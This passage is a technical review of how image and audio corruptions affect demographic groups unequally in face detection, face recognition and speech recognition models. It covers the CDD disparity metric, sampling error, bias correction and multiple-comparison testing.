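Using a different pretrained network can also reverse the result. On FairFace, Dai and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and DINOv3, which was pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. They added noise of severity 4 to photographs of the advantaged group and severity 5 to those of the disadvantaged group. ResNet-18 lost 10.89 points of accuracy on the advantaged group and 20.08 on the disadvantaged group. DINOv3 lost 19.35 and 7.95 points respectively, so it lost more accuracy on the group with the milder noise.

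The two networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so either or both could explain their different results. DINOv3 is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to each other, while ResNet-18 applies small filters across the image. To isolate the effect of pretraining, an evaluator would have to train the same architecture with and without it.

Pretraining could plausibly make a network more robust for some groups than others, since image collections from the web already contain blurred and noisy pictures. If these pictures show one group more often than another, the network will have trained on more corrupted images of that group. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require counting such pictures by group in the pretraining data.

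### Susceptibility and exposure

All the mechanisms so far concern susceptibility, which is how much a given corruption harms a group. In everyday use, a group's loss also depends on exposure: how often its images are corrupted, and how severely. If a share e of a group's images has a particular corruption at a particular severity, then:

Average loss in use = e × drop

Suppose blur lowers accuracy by 10 points for each of two groups, but affects 10% of one group's photographs and 40% of the other's, perhaps because the second group has older phones. The CDD is zero, but the average losses are 1 point and 4 points. Differences in exposure can also hide differences in susceptibility. If blur lowers accuracy by 20 points for the first group and 5 for the second, both lose 2 points on average, although the CDD is 15.

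Dai and colleagues' test with severity 4 for the privileged group and severity 5 for the other combines both sources of disparity. It represents a situation where the privileged group has better images. Comparing it with their test at severity 5 for both groups shows how much of the disparity comes from the unequal noise. The table gives results for ResNet-18 with ordinary training and with FairSAM, their method, which gives both groups equal total weight in training and puts more weight on difficult examples.

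| Training | Severity (advantaged, disadvantaged) | Advantaged group's drop | Disadvantaged group's drop | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5, 5 | 17.04 | 20.08 | 3.04 |
| Ordinary | 4, 5 | 10.89 | 20.08 | 9.19 |
| FairSAM | 5, 5 | 14.67 | 15.39 | 0.72 |
| FairSAM | 4, 5 | 8.45 | 15.39 | 6.94 |

With ordinary training, milder noise reduces the advantaged group's accuracy drop by 6.15 points, which is two-thirds of the 9.19-point disparity. The other 3.04 points remain when the noise is equal for both groups. With FairSAM, the unequal noise accounts for about 90% of the disparity. FairSAM almost removed the difference in susceptibility but left most of the disparity under unequal noise.

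These proportions depend on comparing both groups at severity 5. The difference in susceptibility might be larger or smaller at severity 4, but Dai and colleagues do not report the disadvantaged group's drop at that level.

Two groups can end up with nearly equal accuracy even when one group's photographs are noisier. On clean photographs, the ordinary ResNet-18 was 9 points more accurate for the disadvantaged group. When that group's photographs received the stronger noise, accuracy fell to 63.07% for the advantaged group and 62.88% for the disadvantaged group. An evaluator who looked only at the corrupted images would miss that the disadvantaged group had lost nearly twice as many points as the advantaged group.

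For DINOv3, the unequal noise probably made the disparity look smaller. The advantaged group lost 19.35 points at severity 4 and the disadvantaged group lost 7.95 points at severity 5, giving a CDD of 11.40 points. The advantaged group would presumably lose at least as much at severity 5, so the CDD with equal noise would probably be at least as large.

To estimate the disparity in a real service, an evaluator therefore needs each group's accuracy drop at each severity and how often each severity occurs in that group's images. Unequal exposure can also come from how an organisation collects data. Islam and colleagues simulated this in one version of their census test, where the chance that a value was missing depended on the person's recorded sex, but they studied the overall pattern of answers, not the accuracy for each sex.

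The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A developer can reduce susceptibility by training the model differently, while better lighting, better cameras or a request for a second photograph would reduce exposure. But a test with equal noise does not always separate the two. If one group's supposedly clean photographs were taken in poor light, they may have less contrast, and the same added noise will reduce that group's accuracy more. The result will look like a difference in susceptibility, although the cause is the group's exposure to poor light. Photographing both groups again under the same good lighting and repeating the test would show how much of the difference remains.

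## What tests of face and speech systems have found

Systems that recognise people or estimate their age usually begin with face detection, in which a program draws a box around each face in a picture. If noise makes the detector miss a face, the later steps cannot process it. Two versions of one study examined whether noise causes more missed faces in some groups than in others. Both are now dated because they cover systems from 2021 or earlier.

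### Face detectors

In 2022, Dooley and colleagues tested three commercial face detectors, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic ones, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. They took 66,662 photographs from four datasets and made 75 corrupted versions of each, using the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities. Including the originals, there were 5,066,312 images.

| Dataset | Photographs | Where the group labels come from |
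|---|---|---|
| Adience | 14,919 | Other people judged age and gender |
| Casual Conversations | 21,444 | Participants gave their own age and gender; raters judged skin type and lighting |
| MIAP | 8,194 | Other people judged age and gender |
| UTKFace | 22,105 | An algorithm estimated age, gender and ethnicity, and people checked the results |

Each detector's output on the clean photograph served as the right answer, so the test measures stability and not accuracy.

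Corruption changed the output more for masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and more for feminine-presenting people in 4, with no difference in the remaining one. This surprised Dooley and colleagues, because earlier audits of facial recognition had found worse results for women. They suggest that hairstyles may make feminine-presenting people's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this.

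The oldest group always fared worse than middle-aged people. Darker-skinned people fared worse than lighter-skinned people with all six detectors, and the difference was largest among the young. Only Casual Conversations records skin type, so the skin-type result comes from one dataset.

The commercial detectors were more robust overall, but no less biased. In ten comparisons of gender, age, skin type and lighting across the datasets, a commercial detector was the most biased in four, an academic detector was the most biased in four, and two were ties. The academic detectors' published methods included no steps to make the detectors fair.

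### The size of the differences

The 2022 version reports differences as odds ratios, which are hard to translate into numbers of people. The earlier version, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021), covers only the commercial systems but gives plainer figures. It counts an error whenever a system finds a different number of faces in the corrupted photograph than in the clean one. The error rate on clean photographs is therefore zero, so a group's error rate is also its drop, and the difference between two groups' error rates is a stability version of CDD. The figures below are averages over the three systems and all 75 corruptions.

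| Comparison | Dataset | Error rates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Adience | 19.8% and 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Masculine and feminine | Casual Conversations | 9.6% and 8.9% | 0.7 |
| Masculine and feminine | MIAP | 15.4% and 13.7% | 1.7 |
| Masculine and feminine | UTKFace | About 9.0% each | About 0 |
| Darker and lighter skin | Casual Conversations | 9.7% and 8.5% | 1.2 |
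| Dim and bright lighting | Casual Conversations | 12.5% and 7.8% | 4.7 |

Lighting made much more difference than gender or skin type. The study's conclusion gives increases in error of 20% to 60%, but in these averages only the increase for lighting is that large. The increase is 14% for darker skin and at most 12% for masculine-presenting people.

Some narrower comparisons show larger differences. Among masculine-presenting people aged 19 to 45, the systems made 27 errors on darker-skinned people for every 20 on lighter-skinned people. On Adience, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. These figures average over all severities, including mild corruptions that rarely cause errors for anyone, so the differences at high severity may be larger.

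A face that a detector misses in both the clean and the corrupted photograph adds no error, so the test could favour a group whose faces the detector often misses. Dooley and colleagues put errors on clean images far below 1%, and if that is right, this problem is small. They also drew boxes by hand on 772 images and found a correlation of 0.91 between errors in the face count and ordinary detection precision. That correlation covers all the images together and could be weaker for some groups.

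The 2021 version also measures the true accuracy of Amazon's estimates of gender and age. Most participants in Casual Conversations had stated their gender, and the service got it wrong for 9.1% of clean photographs and 21.6% of corrupted ones. Zoom blur raised the error rate to 61%, which is worse than random guessing, probably because the service often found no face. The age estimates were off by an average of 5.9 years on clean photographs and 8.3 years on corrupted ones.

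All these figures describe the companies' services as they were in May 2021. They can't show how well the current versions work.

### Face recognition and age estimation

A small gap between demographic groups on clean photographs does not guarantee a small gap on degraded ones. Joshi and colleagues tested four face recognition models on about 20,000 CelebA photographs with nine kinds of change, including blur, overexposure, rotation and compression. In verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, OpenFace had the smallest differences between groups on the unchanged photographs but the largest average differences on the changed ones. FaceNet had the smallest average differences on the changed photographs.

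OpenFace was also the least accurate of the four on unchanged photographs, so its small initial gap may reflect poor accuracy for everyone.

Some of the differences that Joshi and colleagues highlight among CelebA's 40 attributes concern appearance. High exposure favoured people with goatees, compression disfavoured people with heavy makeup, and a change in contrast disfavoured people with black hair. These attributes are related to gender and ethnicity, but a result for people with black hair can't be treated as a result for any ethnic group. The study dates from 2022 and the models are older still, so its results too describe past systems.

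In 2021, Nanda and colleagues studied age estimation by measuring how far photographs lay from the decision boundary. They did not test ordinary corruptions. On UTKFace, every network they trained was less robust for people labelled Black and for people aged 40 to 60, and more robust for people labelled Asian and for children up to 15. For people aged 15 to 25 and over 60, the result depended on the network.

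The consistent results suggest that the photographs or their labels are part of the cause. For age, the task itself may be a cause. The networks had to choose an age band, so a small change could move someone aged 40 to 60 into a younger or older band, but could move a child in the youngest band only into an older one. This can't be the whole explanation, because people over 60 could move only into a younger band and their robustness still varied between networks.

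Most of the differences appeared early in training. Nanda and colleagues compared 755 combinations of group and network across five datasets, using two adversarial attacks to estimate distances. In 84% of cases by one attack and 82% by the other, the side that was more robust after one pass through the training data was also more robust at the end of training.

Pretraining appears to be part of the reason. The five networks in that comparison were pretrained on ImageNet, and their robustness already differed between groups after one pass through UTKFace. A sixth network, trained from scratch, showed almost no difference at that point because it was still close to guessing. Some of the differences in the pretrained networks remained after training on faces ended.

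### Light and image quality in 2026

*CIFA*, an audit published in August 2026, tests two networks that classify gender: ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18 used in the CDD experiments, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. It uses photographs that are already dark, bright or blurred and adds no corruption to the test images. For FairFace and UTKFace, it estimates lighting from a photograph's average brightness and quality from how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, then rates each as low, medium or high. CelebA already has labels for blur and eyeglasses.

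The audit first checks each condition alone. It then combines personal characteristics such as race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories to find the combination with the lowest accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst single condition | Worst combined group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, FairFace | 92.78% | 83.38% (low quality) | 71.74% |
| ResNet-50, UTKFace | 92.34% | 86.59% (bright) | 65.91% |
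| ResNet-50, CelebA | 98.94% | 89.31% (blurry) | 91.43% |
| ViT-B/16, FairFace | 93.04% | 87.91% (low quality) | 71.43% |
| ViT-B/16, UTKFace | 93.67% | 90.66% (bright) | 74.19% |
| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 98.73% | 92.79% (eyeglasses) | 90.57% |

The largest gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst combined group is 26.43 percentage points, for ResNet-50 on UTKFace. Both networks did worst on bright photographs in that dataset, although concern about face systems usually focuses on dim ones.

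These differences are not CDDs, because the blurred and sharp photographs in this audit show different people, so the blurred ones have no clean counterparts to compare against. If the low-quality photographs include more small children, for instance, some of the lower accuracy may be due to age. The published results also don't name the combined groups on which the networks performed worst.

The worst-scoring groups are probably small, since 65.91% is the accuracy a network would score by getting 29 of 44 photographs right. The lowest score among many small groups will be partly due to chance. The training also used a single random seed, so how much the results would vary between runs is unknown.

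In the table, ResNet-50 scored 89.31% on blurry CelebA photographs, lower than on its worst combined group. If the combined groups had split up all the blurry photographs without mixing in sharp ones, at least one group would have scored 89.31% or less. The audit must therefore have left blur out of the combinations or excluded small groups that contained blurry photographs.

*CIFA* also reports results for six training methods meant to help the worst-performing groups. Adding blur, noise and brightness changes to the training images raised ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy from 71.43% to 77.42% on FairFace but lowered it from 74.19% to 71.43% on UTKFace. GroupDRO reduced the gap for ResNet-50 on UTKFace from 26.43 points to 16.68, but overall accuracy fell by almost 3 points. No method worked best on every dataset.

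### Speech recognition by language and gender

Speech tests measure a group's loss as the rise in word error rate (WER). Shah and colleagues compared the losses of four multilingual models on English and Spanish, using audiobooks as the clean recordings in both languages. Each table cell gives the rise in WER for English and then for Spanish, in percentage points, averaged over severities.

| Model | Audio processing | Background noise | White noise | Special effects | Echo and room sound |
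|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 6.9 / 14.1 | 2.0 / 7.4 | 3.5 / 5.9 | 1.6 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| Whisper base | 63.6 / 90.9 | 6.6 / 22.7 | 11.0 / 27.3 | 14.8 / 32.5 | 14.5 / 18.0 |
| Canary-1b | 12.3 / 16.4 | 3.0 / 9.6 | 2.7 / 8.2 | 12.7 / 16.0 | 9.3 / 10.9 |
| MMS-1b | 16.3 / 18.5 | 5.5 / 19.7 | 7.0 / 37.1 | 11.1 / 20.0 | 11.9 / 14.9 |

The original column heading labels these figures as normalised for difficulty, but they appear to be plain rises in WER, because the same table lists 205 for Canary on accented Spanish, which the text gives as the rise before normalisation.

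Performance fell more in Spanish than in English in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was Whisper large-v2 under echo and room sound. The size of the difference varied widely, even within one model. For MMS, it was 30.1 points under white noise but 2.2 under audio processing. Attacks designed for each recording also raised the WER more in Spanish for all four models. For Whisper large-v2, the increase was 65.0 points in Spanish and 43.6 in English.

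In Shah and colleagues' table, the difference between the languages under background noise is 5.4 points for Whisper large-v2 and 6.6 for Canary, and under room sound Whisper did slightly better in Spanish. These results do not support their statement that the difference is much greater for Whisper than for Canary under both conditions.

Accented speech raised WER more in Spanish for some models and more in English for others. Canary's WER was 205 points higher on accented Spanish than on Spanish audiobooks, and 4.6 points higher on accented English than on English audiobooks. Whisper base also had a larger increase in Spanish. Whisper large-v2's WER rose by 3.7 points in English and 2.0 in Spanish, and MMS's rose by 18.1 in English and 7.7 in Spanish. These increases also reflect differences in vocabulary and speaking style.

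Shah and colleagues compared women and men by the log ratio of their WERs. By this measure, the models on average did worse on women in the English and Spanish audiobooks, and worse on men in TED talks, recorded meetings and Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The difference was largest in the Spanish audiobooks, where Canary seemed to have the greatest disparity. Attacks on the English audiobooks raised the WER of Whisper large-v2 much more for women than for men.

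According to the introduction to these results, most models are less robust for women, but the results themselves depend on the dataset. The ratios for individual models appear only in charts. A high ratio may reflect a gap that already existed on clean speech. The TED recordings come from only 10 men and 6 women, and the Spanish audiobooks from 10 of each, so one speaker with an unusual voice could affect the result. The newest models tested date from 2024, so this study also describes older systems.

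### Speech recognition by ethnicity and accent

Error rates can differ widely between groups even without added noise. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected the Fair-Speech dataset, about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States who described their own age, gender, ethnicity and first language. On this dataset, Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 7.91% for men and 3.86% for women, and 9.52% for Black speakers and 3.96% for white speakers.

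Some of the other differences were less predictable. Speakers aged 31 to 45 had twice the WER of those aged 46 to 65, and native English speakers had a higher WER than people with another first language. These results are hard to interpret because the groups overlap. For example, far more of the Black speakers' recordings came from men than from women, so the differences by gender and ethnicity are partly confounded.

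In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on these recordings and Common Voice. Five of the models pass the sound to a pretrained language model, which writes the transcript. The researchers degraded the recordings with background noise, echo, inserted silence and masking (blanking out short stretches of sound), each at three levels. They measured inequality by dividing the highest group's WER by the lowest group's, and compared this ratio on degraded and clean recordings.

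On clean recordings, Black speakers had the highest word error rate with all nine models. When masking removed 30% of the sound, the ratio of error rates between ethnic groups fell by 21% to 64%, depending on the model. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to very high error rates in all groups.

The ratio between two groups' error rates can fall even when one group loses more accuracy than the other. On clean audio, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers, a ratio of 3.03 and a gap of 5.7 points. Masking raised its overall WER to 33.9%, where a ratio of 1.2 would mean a gap of about 6 points. The ratio could therefore have fallen by more than half while the gap in points, which CDD tracks, grew.

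Milder damage sometimes increased the ratio, especially between accents. On clean speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the most equal results across accents of the nine models, with a ratio of 1.82, but moderate noise raised it to 2.96. The WER for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while for Canadian accents it fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. Counting the fall as a negative change, the two groups' changes differ by 4.2 points.

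Inserting silence increased the ratio most. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a pause a quarter as long as the recording, the ratio for Whisper small rose from 3.23 to 15.0. The WER became 4.2 times as high for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. Whisper models sometimes produce words that nobody said, and silence triggered this more for some accents than for others. The ratio did not keep rising as the silences got longer.

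Ginjala and colleagues say that everyone in Fair-Speech read the same sentences, so differences between groups must come from the sound or the model. But Veliche and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that people answered broad prompts in their own words. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also describes the recordings as spoken, not read. Differences in vocabulary could therefore explain part of the gaps. *Responsible Benchmarking* also notes that the dataset has no children or old adults, whose speech is likely to be harder for these models.

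### Systems that lack such tests

Recent studies of several kinds of system examine either demographic groups or image quality, but not both. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) compares vision-language models' answers by gender, race and age, using more than 100,000 image-question pairs per model. Each pair combines a real photograph of a face with a question about hiring, law or healthcare. *VisMoDAl* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how corruption affects captioning models, to find the images on which a model does badly.

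No published test appears to corrupt images and then compare a current vision-language model's losses by demographic group. Such a test would need to check the answers as well as the differences between groups, because Khazaie and colleagues found that a model that treats every group unsafely can still show a small gap.

Tests of pedestrian detection are similarly incomplete. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares eight detectors by pedestrians' pose and by how much of the body is hidden. It cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults, and darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people. Poor light could plausibly widen these gaps, but there seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 that measures the effect by group. Medical imaging does have a related study, by Wohlrapp and colleagues, of noisy scans restored by AI.

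### Which groups lose more

Results for gender depend on the task. Corruption changed face detectors' output more for masculine-presenting people, while in the hair-colour network that Dai and colleagues tested, noise lowered accuracy almost only for women. These results are compatible because the hair-colour network probably defaults to "not blond", which is correct for nearly all the men, and a face detector has no comparable default.

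Results can differ even within one task. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds demographic labels to a face detection dataset, cites one earlier study in which detectors did better on women and another in which they did better on men. The choice of photographs may explain some of this. In 2021, the commercial detectors showed no gender difference on UTKFace but a 1.7-point difference on MIAP.

Findings on skin colour are more consistent. All six detectors that Dooley and colleagues tested were less stable for darker-skinned people, and *WIDER-FAIR* reports that earlier face detection studies agree on this disadvantage. Its size varied with lighting in the 2021 test of commercial systems. The odds of an error were 9% higher for darker skin in bright light and 3% higher in dim light, where errors were more common for everyone.

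The group with lower accuracy on clean inputs does not always lose more accuracy when inputs are corrupted. In the FairFace test by Dai and colleagues, noise reduced accuracy more for the group with higher accuracy on clean images. Which group loses more can also depend on the type of corruption. With Whisper large-v2, background noise worsened performance by 5.4 points more for Spanish than for English, but echo and room sound worsened it by 1 point more for English.

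## Sampling error and the choice of corruptions, severities and groups

Many of the differences in these tests are only a point or two. A difference that small may depend on which people happened to be in the test set. It may also depend on the evaluator's choices, such as which corruption to apply and how to divide people into groups.

### The standard error of a drop

The standard error of a result is roughly how far it typically falls from the true value because the test covers only a sample of people. A drop is the group's average score when each person scores 1, −1 or 0, as described earlier. Let b be the share of people whose result goes from right to wrong (a score of 1), c the share whose result goes from wrong to right (−1), and n the number of people:

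Drop = b − c

Standard error of the drop = √([b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ n)

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the scores. A squared score is 1 for everyone whose result changed and 0 for everyone else, so the average squared score is b + c. Subtracting the square of the average score gives the variance.

Suppose a group has 1,000 people, and blurring their images changes the model's result from right to wrong for 12% of them and from wrong to right for 4%. Accuracy drops by 8 points, with a standard error of 1.24 points. If clean accuracy is 90%, the standard error would be 1.54 points with separate samples of 1,000 people for the clean and blurred images, so testing the same people on both gives a more precise estimate.

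If a second group of the same size has the same rates of change, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' drops is √(1.24² + 1.24²), or 1.75 points. The true disparity is then zero, but one test in twenty would still give a CDD above 3.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true disparity of 3 points at the 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 2,700 people in each group.

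Papers rarely publish b and c, but the accuracies limit the range of the standard error. For a single trained model, the standard error is smallest if corruption never turns a wrong answer right, and largest if it turns every wrong answer right. For the untreated hair-colour network that Dai and colleagues tested, it is between about 0.3 and 0.5 points, assuming they used the whole CelebA test set. The CDD of 10.77 points is therefore far too large to be sampling error.

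The chest X-ray result is less certain. With about 100 images in each group, its CDD of 15.38 points has a standard error between about 4 and 10 points. On the same X-rays, Dai and colleagues rank FairSAM ahead of SAM because its CDD was 0.46 points and SAM's was 0.60. That difference of 0.14 points is smaller than the one point that a single image contributes in a group of 100.

The formula treats every image as an independent observation. If the test set has several photographs of each person, the true standard error is usually larger than the formula gives. An evaluator can allow for this with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The evaluator should sample people rather than single images, and include all of a person's images each time that person is drawn.

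### Why CDD tends to be too high

Over many tests, errors in the signed difference between two drops cancel out. CDD is the absolute value of that difference, so when the true disparity is zero, errors in either direction increase CDD. In that case, if the signed difference is normally distributed, the average CDD is about 0.8 times the standard error. The table uses the same rates of change as before and gives figures in percentage points.

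| People in each group | Standard error of the difference | Average CDD if the true disparity is zero | CDD that one test in twenty would exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.1 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, and find it in others by simulation. One of these summaries is the gap between the highest and lowest group, which CDD uses when there are more than two groups. The bias grew as they divided 5,000 simulated people into more groups. In the example here, splitting the same 2,000 people into eight equal groups instead of two would raise the average CDD from 1.4 points to about 7, with no true disparity in either case.

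Lum and colleagues correct the bias for one summary, the variance of performance across groups. On average, the observed variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so they subtract that amount. Applied to two groups whose drops have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the correction becomes:

Corrected CDD² = observed CDD² − SE₁² − SE₂²

Here the observed CDD keeps the signs of the drops, and a negative result counts as zero. With 1,000 people in each group, an observed CDD of 3 points becomes 2.4 points, and an observed CDD of 1.4 points becomes zero.

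Bootstrapping doesn't remove the bias, because resampling adds a second layer of sampling error to the one already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally large groups with the same true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, no ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance contained zero, even when they applied the correction above. When they corrected for both layers, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. They also tested a real classifier that predicts income. Its true positive rates appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups without the double correction, but with it the intervals included zero.

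With only two groups, the evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty by calculating an interval for the signed difference and checking whether it includes zero.

The bias also distorts comparisons between models, because it is largest where the true gap is smallest. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. One model has no gap in true positive rates between the groups, and the other has a gap of 5 points. On average, the measured gap is 1.99 points too large for the first model and 0.04 points too large for the second, so the models appear to differ by about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten such tests reduces the noise, but the expected difference is still about 3 points. Averaging CDD values over many corruptions likewise does not remove the bias.

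The method for building an interval also affects an audit's conclusion. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two bootstrap methods that gave intervals of equal width from the same data. Switching methods raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. The remaining audits were inconclusive.

### Variation between training runs

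A larger test set does not remove the variation caused by randomness in training. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites earlier work in which changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, greatly changed a model's measured fairness.

Dai and colleagues ran each experiment three times. They leave standard deviations out of their main results because they consider training stable, with standard deviations usually below 0.1%. But in their sensitivity tests on FairFace, only one of the 52 standard deviations reported for group accuracy is below 0.1 points, and those on corrupted photographs range from 0.46 to 3.21 points. These tests cover 13 combinations of two FairSAM settings: the total weight each group receives in training, and ρ, the size of the parameter changes that training should make the network withstand.

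The table shows the CDD for each value of ρ, in percentage points. The default is 0.05.

| ρ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CDD | 1.83 | 1.13 | 2.53 | 1.76 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Standard deviation | 1.44 | 2.76 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

At 0.02 and 0.08, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Three runs are too few to separate the low value at 0.05 from its closest alternatives, though Dai and colleagues take it as support for their default. The means at 0.05 and 0.07 differ by 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.53. The lowest of 13 noisy averages is also likely to be low partly by chance.

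The choice of ρ could have changed the ranking of methods. At ρ = 0.03, FairSAM's mean CDD was 2.53 points, higher than the 1.88 for GroupSAM and 2.14 for SAM in the main FairFace results.

These standard deviations measure only the variation between trained networks. If every run used the same test photographs, testing on a different sample of people could shift all the results together. Given the published accuracies, an evaluator would need more than 18,000 people in each group to distinguish a CDD of 0.69 points from zero.

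### Unequal sample sizes in a speech test

Corruption can appear to widen a gap between groups simply because the corrupted test is smaller. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared equal error rates for women and men across 12 speaker verification models, which judge whether two recordings come from the same person. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers.

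On clean recordings, the absolute gap in error rate between women and men averaged 0.86 points across the models. The table shows this average for nine noisy conditions, followed in brackets by women's average error rate minus men's. A lower decibel (dB) value means louder noise relative to the voice.

| Noise | 25 dB | 15 dB | 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.91 (−0.2) | 1.29 (−0.7) | 2.22 (−2.1) |
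| Environmental | 1.82 (−1.6) | 2.30 (−1.6) | 1.28 (+0.1) |
| Crosstalk | 1.22 (+0.5) | 4.93 (+3.4) | 2.78 (+0.3) |

All nine absolute gaps are larger than the clean one, but the gaps don't rise steadily with the noise level in any of the three rows. Kamel and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons of recordings for each sex in the clean test and 555 in each noisy one. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it was about three times as large in the noisy tests.

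A rough calculation that treats the comparisons as independent suggests that sampling error alone would produce an average absolute gap of about half a point on clean recordings and 1.5 to 2.3 points on noisy ones. Only the gap for crosstalk at 15 dB is clearly above that range. The comparisons reuse speakers, so the true sampling error is probably larger.

Dividing the noisy gap by the clean gap gave ratios from −157.6 to +193.7. Both extremes come from one model, whose clean gap was only 0.04 points. Subtracting one gap from the other, as CDD does, would instead give changes of roughly 6 and 8 points. Kamel and colleagues recommend absolute gaps over ratios for this reason, but add that these still need a measure of sampling error.

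### Which corruptions to test

Each of Dai and colleagues' main results covers one corruption, and the disparity may differ under another. An equal average over the 15 ImageNet-C types gives snow as much weight as noise, even for a hospital's X-rays, so it isn't necessarily better. Weighting each corruption by how often it occurs in use would avoid this. Results for each corruption should appear beside the average, since an average can hide a rare corruption that severely harms one group.

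Corruptions also occur together, as in a photograph that is both dark and blurred. Kamel and colleagues tested whether the combined effect of two conditions equals the sum of their separate effects. For emotional speech with added noise, the error rate of models designed to recognise speakers averaged 0.9 points above this sum, with individual results ranging from 5.9 points below to 13.9 above. Each condition had only about 288 comparisons, so sampling error probably explains part of this spread, but the small average does not justify skipping tests of combined corruptions.

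Dai and colleagues describe the corruptions they study as natural, such as sensor noise and weather, but generate them with algorithms. This gives every corrupted image an exact clean counterpart and lets the evaluator apply the same severity to both groups. Real corruption can behave differently. A phone in dim light brightens the picture, smooths away some of the noise and compresses the result, whereas a test usually adds noise to a finished photograph.

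Collections of naturally poor photographs avoid this problem, but their clean and poor images usually show different people, as in the *CIFA* audit. This makes the cause of a difference harder to identify and the estimate less precise than one from testing the same people twice. In the earlier example, separate samples would need about 55% more people to reach the same standard error. Photographing each person in both good and bad conditions would combine real damage with matched pairs, but it would cost more.

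Whatever the source of a corruption, the evaluator should check that it took effect. An older version of the InterBias-SV code substitutes Gaussian noise when it cannot find a noise recording, and returns the original audio if compression fails. Kamel and colleagues note that not all their results came from this version.

### Which severities to test

A disparity can grow with severity and then shrink as the model's accuracy approaches chance, so a test at a single severity can miss it. Plotting the difference between groups across severities avoids this, provided that the difference is signed. Sampling error would keep the absolute difference above zero even if the model were equally robust for all groups.

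Dai and colleagues plot CDD at all five severities of snow for FairSAM and related methods, and FairSAM has the lowest value at every severity. This is evidence that the result does not depend on one severity. But the five comparisons presumably use the same networks and photographs, so they are not independent. If a method's CDD is low at severity 2 because of the particular sample, it will probably be low at severity 3 for the same reason.

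To choose a main severity, the evaluator can compare the test images at each severity with a sample from the service where the model will run, and pick the level that looks most similar. The evaluator should choose both the severity and the scale before seeing the results.

### Many comparisons and small groups

Testing 15 corruptions at five severities gives 75 comparisons. If the model has no true disparity in any of them, a 5% significance test will still flag about four on average.

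The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. For each comparison, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true disparity were zero. The evaluator then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k ÷ 75. The procedure flags every comparison up to that rank. If only one comparison stands out, its p-value must be below about 0.0007 to be flagged, which in the example with 1,000 people per group requires a CDD of at least about 6 points.

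Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, prove that this procedure works with their fairness test on large samples when the groups do not overlap. The proof does not cover tests on 75 corruptions of the same photographs, because the results of those tests are related.

Combining attributes such as race and age can leave very few people in each group. In the census data that Lum and colleagues used, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. If corruption changes none of the results in a group of 20 people, every bootstrap sample gives a drop of zero, so the interval has no width, even though corruption could plausibly affect up to 14% of the wider group.

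Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, use synthetic patient records to calculate the smallest true gap in equalised odds that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting. Groups defined by both race and insurance had the largest average gap, 70 points, but the smallest of these groups contained only about three ill patients. By their formula, a gap would have to be 102 points to be detectable, which is impossible because the maximum is 100. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest detectable gap between age groups was 33 points, so the lack of significance is not evidence that the model treated them equally.

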